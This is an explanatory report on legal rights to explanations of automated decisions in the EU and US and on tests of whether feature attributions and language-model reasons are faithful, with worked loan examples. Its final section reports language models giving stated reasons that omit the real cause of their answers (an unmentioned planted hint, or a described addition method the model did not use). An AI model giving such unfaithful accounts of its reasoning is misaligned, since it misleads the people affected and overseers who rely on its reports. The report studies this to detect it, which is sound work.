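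The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and the system's complexity is no excuse. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had recommended in 2017.

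The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. A plausible account of some other procedure would not meet the requirement, even if it satisfied the customer. The Court also held that if the real profiling differed from what the company had told CK, the company had to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores, so CK still had no direct way to test the explanation. She can check whether her own data are correct, and the data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from the company.

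Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise such a secret, and the Court found this general rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. It may still let the company keep its formula secret. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

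Article 23 allows EU and national legislators to restrict the right in order to protect criminal investigations, so the law may bar a bank from telling a customer that it suspects money laundering. The restriction must be set out in legislation, not just in the bank's terms and conditions, and it must respect the essence of the right and be necessary and proportionate.

### Two replies to a refused borrower

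Suppose a lender's network refuses a loan of €10,000 and no employee looks at the application. The applicant asks why, and the lender replies:

> Our automated system assessed 21 factors in your financial profile and weighted them equally. Your result was below our minimum. We cannot tell you more because our scoring method is a trade secret.

This reply would fail because the applicant cannot tell which data the lender used, and the Austrian court had already found "equal weighting" insufficient in CK's case. The lender has also decided for itself that secrecy outweighs his right. Enclosing the network's weights would not make the letter sufficient.

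A better reply might read:

> Our computer system refused your loan application without a decision by a member of staff. It estimated that you were 71% likely to repay, and we lend only at 75% or above. The enclosed page lists all 21 items of information about you that the system used, with their values. You pay €900 a month on existing debts, out of an income of €2,500. If you had been paying €600 and everything else had been the same, the system would have approved the loan. It would also have approved a loan of €6,000 on your present figures. We may change the system before you apply again. If any item on the enclosed page is wrong, please tell us. You can also give us your point of view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

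This letter would probably satisfy the judgment, though the Court left national courts to decide whether a counterfactual is enough in a particular case. The lender can check both counterfactuals by rerunning the network with the altered figures. If the lender added that the debts were the main reason for the refusal, that claim would depend on an attribution method and be only as reliable as the method. The judgment does not expressly require the lender to justify its 75% threshold.

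### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk). The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

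Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under its critical infrastructure entry. The areas covered include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Credit scoring of individuals is on the list, but the entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. EU or national law can make further exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

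Because of this last limit, a borrower refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, points out that Article 86 can also cover systems that only advise a human and systems that process no personal data. The applicant whose loan officer weighed the score against other considerations might therefore have a claim. AlgoSoc also worries that companies will avoid Article 86 by claiming that their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task, which can take it out of the high-risk category. Credit scorers should not be able to do this, because the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk.

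The date from which people can use Article 86 is less clear. A consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), which postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems but did not amend Article 86 or explicitly postpone it. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, so formally the right already applies.

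But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. A deployer can argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk", so nobody has a claim under Article 86. An applicant can reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators who wanted to delay the right could have said so.

A second problem is that the Act may not cover older systems. Under the amended Article 111, it generally applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date (December 2027 for credit scoring) only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. According to the preamble, further units of the same model are treated the same way as long as its design stays the same. Read literally, this could let a bank use its current credit-scoring network for years without owing anyone an explanation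 under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Patients have less to gain from Article 86 of the AI Act than it may seem. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) imagines a radiologist whose system gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant. When the patient asks why, the radiologist has only the number and a heat map. Ankolekar points out that under the GDPR, a doctor's involvement is supposed to protect the patient but can also remove her right to an explanation, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Ankolekar thinks the AI Act gives such patients a legal basis for asking. But Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic systems are high-risk because they are medical devices, which fall under Annex I. This patient would have to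 rely mainly on the law of informed consent.

### What loan officers and regulators receive

None of these provisions gives the loan officer a right to an explanation of each score. Article 13 of the AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Chung and colleagues criticise the Act for setting no measurable threshold for this. The duty does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

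Regulators can demand much more than applicants or loan officers can. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need, including trade secrets. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order operators to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them. The office mainly supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built by the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model. It therefore usually wouldn't supervise an ordinary bank's credit model, which would fall to a national authority.

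Chung and colleagues expected the proposed AI Liability Directive to create the strongest pressure to explain. Under it, some companies would have had to disprove that their system caused the damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Reasons for removing a post

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, entitles a different kind of decision subject to reasons. Suppose a social network removes a mortgage broker's advertisement because a deep network has classified it as a scam. Article 17 requires the service to send the broker a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the restriction and its duration, the facts the service relied on, the law or contract term it applied, and how the broker can appeal. The service must also disclose whether it used automated means to detect the advertisement or to make the decision.

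It need not explain how the classifier reached its output. A statement such as "Our automated system flagged this advertisement because it promises guaranteed approval, which our terms prohibit" could be enough, if true. This may be more useful to the broker than an attribution, because he can deny having made the promise.

Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so the service would owe the broker no statement if he were a spammer posting thousands of fake offers through bot accounts. The same is true when it has no electronic contact details for the user, or when it acts on a formal order from a court or authority to remove illegal content. Such orders have their own rules on informing the user, which can protect a criminal investigation.

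### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. The lender can include them in its notice of refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Under the regulation, as quoted by Chung and colleagues, a lender does not give sufficient reasons by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or by citing its internal standards. The first reply to the €10,000 borrower would therefore be insufficient in the United States too.

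An acceptable notice can still be very short. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". "Ratio of debt to income" could therefore be an adequate reason, even if the notice doesn't state what ratio the lender required or what change would have led to approval. The lender doesn't have to disclose its formula either, so it has little need to invoke trade secrets.

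Chung and colleagues conclude that the regulation rules out any black-box system that does not let the lender isolate the main factors. But in practice, a lender can still keep its network and take the top few features from an attribution program. It complies if those features were the principal reasons, which depends on the quality of the attribution.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that a lender cannot excuse missing or inaccurate reasons by saying that its model is too opaque. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing these circulars should check whether they still stand. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so withdrawing a circular does not remove it.

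Minnesota goes further for the decisions its privacy law covers. If a company profiles someone to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, that person can question the result and learn the reason for it. Where feasible, the company must also tell her what she could have done to get a different decision and what she could do in future. She can review the data and, if they were wrong, have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. These rights come close to supporting the kind of self-advocacy that Vredenburgh wants explanations to support. But the company need not reveal trade secrets, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Banks and credit unions are exempt, so most people who are refused loans in Minnesota still depend on the federal rules.

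### Whether the ban on manipulation could reach an explanation

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright. One of them is the use of a system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if four further conditions hold:

1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
2. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
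3. It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Omnibus did not delay it. According to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

This wording does not exclude explanations. The clearest case would be a lender's chatbot designed to give borrowers false reasons why an expensive loan suits them. If a borrower takes the loan for those reasons and then cannot repay it, the chatbot could meet all the conditions. It is less clear whether the wording covers the fairwashing lender, which picks the attribution method that hides its discrimination. Its letter may persuade applicants not to complain, and giving up a justified complaint may be a significant harm. But the lender could argue that its staff carried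 out the deception when they chose the method, and that the AI system deployed no deceptive technique.

Many bad explanations would fall outside the ban. "Our model assessed 21 factors" is uninformative, but showing that it changed anyone's decision is hard. A lender that unknowingly sends an unfaithful attribution has not used a purposefully deceptive technique, although it may have breached the GDPR. These readings are tentative. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission concluded in May 2026 that it was too early to assess how the prohibitions work.

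## Checking whether an explanation matches the model

A lender in the European Union that automatically refuses applicants must describe the procedure it actually applied. If its refusal letters rely on feature attribution, it needs a way to check whether the attributions are correct. Researchers have developed several tests for this, but "correct" has two meanings, and an attribution can satisfy only one of them.

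### True of the model or true of the world

An attribution is true of the model if it correctly describes how the output depends on each feature. It is true of the world if the features it ranks highly also carry information about what the model predicts, such as repayment. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* illustrates the difference with two questions an applicant might ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy".

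Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show that the two can come apart even when the model is perfect. In their example, here with one sign reversed, a model has to predict a quantity z from two features:

x₁ = z + d
x₂ = d

The disturbance d is unrelated to z. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the disturbance and always gives exactly z. Something similar could happen in medicine if a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while blood pressure also depends on age. A good model then has to subtract the part of blood pressure that comes from age.

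Suppose z = 2 and d = 3, so x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3, and the output is 2. An attribution method that compares this input with a baseline of zeros gives +5 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. But someone who knew only that x₂ is 3 could predict z no better than someone who knew nothing. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it improves predictions without being predictive on its own.

The −3 describes the formula correctly. If a programmer changes x₂ from 3 to 4 and leaves x₁ at 5, the output falls from 2 to 1. In the world, however, d is also part of x₁, so when d rises to 4, x₁ rises to 6 and the output stays at 2. The explanation is faithful to the model, but it misleads a doctor who reads the −3 as "her age protects her from the disease".

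This affects most of the common methods. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, integrated gradients, the surrogate method LIME and counterfactual explanations among those that give importance to suppressors. An auditor who sees a large attribution for ethnicity therefore cannot conclude that the network uses ethnicity as a sign of bad credit. The network may be using it to remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Even a model as simple as x₁ − x₂ can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about x₂.

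Haufe and colleagues conclude that current attribution methods cannot reliably serve their usual purposes, including checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions. This is convincing for a doctor who wants to know what to treat, but less so for a refused applicant who asks what the network did with his data, since a suppressor may really have lowered his score. The importance of their conclusion also depends on how common suppressors are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods could not reject suppressors in simulated data, but concedes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields.

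The Pattern approach is one alternative for questions about the world. It relates a linear model's output to each feature separately, so it assigns x₂ no importance. Haufe and colleagues report that its recent extensions to nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal, also assign no importance to suppressors under well-defined conditions.

### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

The SHAP program that AlMarri and colleagues ran on loan applications estimates Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

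φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and n is the number of features. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have baseline values. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i also switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i.

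Suppose a lender's score is monthly income, in thousands of euros, multiplied by years in the current job. The two features interact, because the effect of income depends on the number of years. An applicant earns €2,000 a month and has been in his job for three years, so his score is 6. The table shows the scores needed for two baselines. One sets both features to zero, and the other is a typical borrower who earns €3,000 a month and has been in the job for one year.

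| Values taken from the applicant | Score with a baseline of zeros | Score with a typical borrower as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Income only | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Years only | 0 × 3 = 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Both | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

With two features there are two orders, so each change counts for half:

- Baseline of zeros: income gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = +3, and years get ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = +3.
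- Typical borrower: income gets ½(2 − 3) + ½(6 − 9) = −2, and years get ½(9 − 3) + ½(6 − 2) = +5.

Income counts in the applicant's favour when the baseline is a person with no income and no job, and against him when the baseline is a typical borrower. Both calculations are correct, and they use the same applicant and the same model.

The typical borrower seems a better baseline for a refusal letter than a person with zero for every feature, because applicants don't ask why they did worse than someone with nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. But with an average baseline in a linear model, any feature on which the applicant is exactly average gets an attribution of zero, even if a higher value would have got him the loan.

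*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three other ways lenders can fill in the missing values: drawing them at random, drawing them from cases that match the applicant on the known features, and deriving them from a causal model of the data. Defenders of Shapley values often point out that only one method satisfies certain reasonable axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this uniqueness means nothing in practice because the different versions give such different results. Some versions credit features that the model never uses.

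*OperatorSHAP* (2026) therefore advises researchers to report the baseline with the attribution. In its comparison on two physics problems, the choice of baseline made no meaningful difference to measured faithfulness. So a lender probably cannot find the right baseline by comparing faithfulness scores, and has to decide which comparison the applicant needs.

### Randomising the model

The easiest test is to replace a model's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. After each step, they compared the new heat maps with the original ones. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a heat map that described what it learned should change.

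They also shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heat map stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The two methods that passed were the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with GradCAM. In both cases, the maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program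 that outlines shapes without using the network.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. The signs of its attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would also pass. Failing is not always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data, and that guided backpropagation passed on custom tasks where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label.

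Researchers still use the test. Some now average its results over noisy copies of the input to make them less erratic, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and found that the maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper treats the test as one diagnostic among several because of its known shortcomings. Even so, SplitLRP is probably a poor choice for finding faults in those three layers.

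### Deleting features and retraining

If the network relied on the features that an explanation ranks highest, deleting them should damage its predictions. The simplest test is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. But the network wasn't trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so accuracy may fall because the images differ from the training data rather than because they lack information.

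Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images altered in the same way still reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

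Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after deleting random pixels.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion on any of the three datasets, and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random deletion. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not, even though it also combines 15 estimates, so extra computation alone does not help.

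Even a method that passes ROAR may not describe the original network, because ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks. Redundant features can also hide what the original network used. If an application contains both monthly and annual income, a network retrained without monthly income can use annual income instead. Accuracy then stays the same, even if the original network depended on monthly income. Hooker and colleagues recommend deleting features in several steps and watching for a sudden fall in accuracy when the last redundant feature is removed.

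Deletion tests also cannot reveal suppressors. Haufe and colleagues point out that without x₂, no model can subtract the disturbance from x₁, so accuracy falls and a method that assigns importance to x₂ appears faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a later variant, ROAD, are biased towards blurry maps. This bias may partly explain the original ROAR results, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods removed whole objects while the others scattered their deletions across the image.

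### Planting a known answer

Researchers can train a network to rely on features they chose, so they don't have to guess what it used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol for text classifiers in which Bastings and colleagues insert words that give away the label into the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses those words, and check whether the attribution method ranks them near the top.

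Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have developed this idea further. *XAI-Units* (2025) is modelled on unit tests, which programmers use to check each small part of a program separately. Its models have known formulas, so the correct attributions can be worked out from the formula and a stated baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance by intervening on the input and measuring how much the prediction changes.

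Before trusting such a benchmark, a lender should check how it defines a correct attribution. If the benchmark uses the formula x₁ − x₂ and a baseline of zeros, the correct attribution for x₂ in the example above is −3. In the datasets that Haufe and colleagues favour, which mark the features associated with the target, the correct answer is zero, so no method can be right on both.

Newer benchmarks have not identified a single best attribution method. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which used synthetic tables and two standard real datasets, one of them about credit, no method was best under all conditions. The paper warns against choosing a method by reputation and suggests that automated model-building software should show users how accurate each method has proved.

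Results can vary even within one experiment. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small edit to test whether attribution methods could pick out the internal features of a language model that the edit had affected. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when the edit inserted something but 0.520 when it removed something, and the other methods did no better on removals. The experimenters checked the edits with an imperfect signal, but it was slightly more accurate for removals, so it does not explain the gap. A user who saw only the insertion result would trust the method far too much.

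An attribution program that succeeds on planted data may still fail on the lender's own network, which may combine features in ways nobody thought to plant. Haufe and colleagues accept that such benchmarks provide only partial validation and are best at exposing failures. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends simulations that resemble the intended application. A lender could generate artificial borrowers with realistic incomes and debts, decide what makes them default, train a network on them, and test its attribution program on that network.

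### Changing the input slightly

Two applicants with nearly identical finances and the same outcome would expect similar explanations. To test for stability, a developer can raise an applicant's income by one euro, or rerun the program on the unchanged application, and compare the attributions. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) report in *Why do explanations fail?* that researchers have widely observed such inconsistencies, especially in post-hoc methods.

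Sometimes the problem is in the explanation program. Many of these programs draw random samples, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* gives an example in which SHAP, run with two different random seeds, produces two different sets of "important" features for the same applicant. Drawing more samples reduces this noise but requires more computation. A lender could also use a program that does not sample at random.

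In other cases the model causes the instability. If a network's output is very different for a debt ratio of 39% than for one of 41%, a faithful explanation has to change too. Bove and colleagues therefore argue that instability can be either a failure or a desired property. A stable explanation can also be worthless, such as a letter that gives "high debt" as the reason in every case.

Explanations can also change when the lender retrains its network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two networks predict repayment equally well, but one relies mostly on monthly income and the other mostly on annual income. A faithful ranking puts monthly income first for one network and annual income first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must either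 be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the preprint's theorems, so a mistake in the reasoning is unlikely. However, this check does not show whether a particular lender's features are correlated enough for the result to matter.

### What no attribution can guarantee

An applicant might see a positive attribution for income and conclude that a higher income would raise his score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such conclusions can be no better than guesses. Their main theorem has four conditions:

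1. The attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear, meaning that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.
3. The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
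4. The model could be any member of a rich class, which contains models with any given behaviour near the applicant and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the conditions on the method, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last one. Now take any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with income. According to the theorem,

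specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the probability, for the worst-case model, of detecting that the score falls with income when it does. Specificity is the worst-case probability of not raising a false alarm when the score rises. A test that detects a falling score at least 80% of the time for every model must therefore raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time, or arbitrarily close to that, for some model. Guessing "falling" at random 80% of the time does equally well in the worst case.

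For example, suppose two lenders use networks that score applicants on income alone. Both networks give a score of 0.5 at the baseline income of €2,000 and 0.7 at the applicant's income of €2,500. By completeness, both must give income an attribution of 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2. But one network's score keeps rising beyond €2,500, while the other's peaks at €2,400 and then falls. A raise would therefore increase the applicant's score with one lender and lower it with the other, even though the attributions are identical. For the same reason, a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the score.

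The theorem concerns the worst case, and networks trained on real data may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by rerunning the networks with altered feature values. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

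The image results are less worrying than they sound, because the experiments tested single pixels and few users care what one pixel does. The results for tables are more serious, because applicants do ask about the features a lender uses. SHAP compares an applicant with a baseline that may be far from his own values, but he is asking what would happen if those values changed slightly, so the results don't show that SHAP miscalculates.

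He can get a better answer if somebody runs the model again with a different income. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs are enough to find out whether the output responds to a feature at all. For a single feature, n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range searched, ε is the smallest effect that matters, and L is the greatest steepness the model can have. For an effect of 0.01 within a range of 0.05, with L = 1, this is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing ten features together takes about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. Checking one counterfactual in a refusal letter takes only one extra run.

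An explanation can also attribute a model's output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual features fails even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and that grouped attribution can avoid the problem. For example, a lender could report one number for monthly and annual income together.

### When methods disagree

Developers who distrust one explanation method often try several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

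Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and integrated gradients, to tables, news articles and photographs. They checked how many of the top features two methods shared, whether those features had the same rank and sign, and how well the whole rankings matched.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Criminal records, 7 features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
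| German loan applications, 20 features | Generally stronger disagreement than for the criminal records |
| News articles, each word a feature | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same rank in both methods |
| Photographs divided into regions | LIME and SHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, each pixel a feature | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 |

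Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple weighted-sum model. A lender that uses a deep network with 21 features should therefore expect disagreement.

Bove and colleagues observe that two explanation methods can disagree and both be faithful to the model. Plain gradients describe how the model's output responds to tiny changes in the applicant's data, while SHAP compares him with a baseline. But when a lender writes that "income was the main reason," the applicant can't see that the lender chose between methods, and a dishonest lender can choose whichever answer suits it.

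In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Choosing the answer most methods agree on is not much safer, because similar methods can share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also describes a way to train a network so that different methods agree more about it. This could make the network's explanations less confusing, but agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that they are right.

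### What a user, an auditor and a developer can check

A refused loan applicant can check whether his data are correct, but he can't check an attribution because he sees only one decision and one explanation. He can test a counterfactual only by changing his circumstances and applying again. If the software lets a loan officer edit the application, she can lower the debts to the figure in the letter and see whether the refusal becomes an approval.

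Applicants could also pool their letters and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) analyses how well a group, or an auditor acting for it, could check whether the collected decisions and explanations are consistent. The check can require an enormous number of queries, especially when there are many features. It is harder when explanations are more local, because if each one applies only to people almost identical to the recipient, two applicants will rarely receive letters that could contradict each other. The paper concludes that in complex cases users may have no way to verify that the explanations are not made up.

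An auditor who can choose which applications to submit can test counterfactuals directly and change one feature at a time, for example to find out whether a small raise helps or hurts. Honest explanations can speed this up. *XAudit* (2022) found that counterfactuals were extremely helpful for auditing whether a model was sensitive to a particular feature, and that explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries, though not the number in the worst case. But its models were linear classifiers and decision trees, so the reduction may be smaller for deep networks. The auditor should also compute her own attributions, using a baseline she chooses, instead of relying on the lender's.

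Only the developer can run every test, because randomising the weights requires access to them, and deletion with retraining also requires the training data. Before the lender sends out attributions, its developer can reject methods that ignore the weights, test the others on artificial borrowers, and repeat the calculation with new random seeds. The developer can also train a second, equally accurate network and explain the same refusals with it. If the main reason changes for many applicants, the lender should not tell them that their finances alone determined that reason.

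## Checking whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A lender could have a language model assess each application and write out its reasons, instead of using an attribution program. Applicants would find a paragraph easier to read than 21 numbers. But the lender would still have to check whether the paragraph is faithful, which requires different tests.

### How stated reasons come about

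Attributions come from measurements of the model, but a language model writes its stated reasons the same way it writes the recommendation itself, one likely word after another. No step checks those reasons against the computation that produced the recommendation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts calculated the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model presumably learned this description from textbooks, which explain addition that way.

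Training on human feedback can make the problem worse, because raters reward reasons that convince them. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) note in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that such feedback may favour answers that match people's beliefs over true ones. False explanations persuaded their participants more than honest ones did.

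Asking a model for reasons can also change what it does, whereas an attribution program leaves the model unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions less accurate.

When a language model writes a chain of thought before its answer, that text becomes part of the input used to produce the answer and can influence it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud. Reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it, though they may still correctly describe what did.

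### The hint test

Researchers cannot look up a model's real reasons, but they can plant one and see whether the model reports it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of these cases come with reasons that mention the hint's influence.

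The result is a rate:

rate = (changed answers whose reasons mention the hint) / (all answers changed by the hint)

In a hypothetical example, a lender gives a language model 500 loan applications, and the model recommends approving 400 of them. The lender then adds one line to each of the 400: "The branch manager expects this applicant to default." The model now recommends refusing 120 of them. Its stated reasons mention the manager's opinion in 30 of these cases, a rate of 30/120 = 25%. The other 90 applicants would read that they were refused for their debts or short employment, although the model recommended approving them without the added line. The rate excludes the 280 applications whose recommendations did not change, because the line had no visible effect on them.

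Some of the 120 changes may be due to chance, since the same model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the lender repeats the 400 applications without the added line and 20 become refusals anyway. Then roughly 100 changes are due to the hint, and if all 30 mentions are among them, the rate is 30%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

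The rate also does not measure how many people receive false reasons. A model that changes only eight recommendations and mentions the hint in two of them still scores 25%, but it misleads six applicants instead of 90.

### What the test has found since 2023

Turpin and co-authors introduced the test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options of multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

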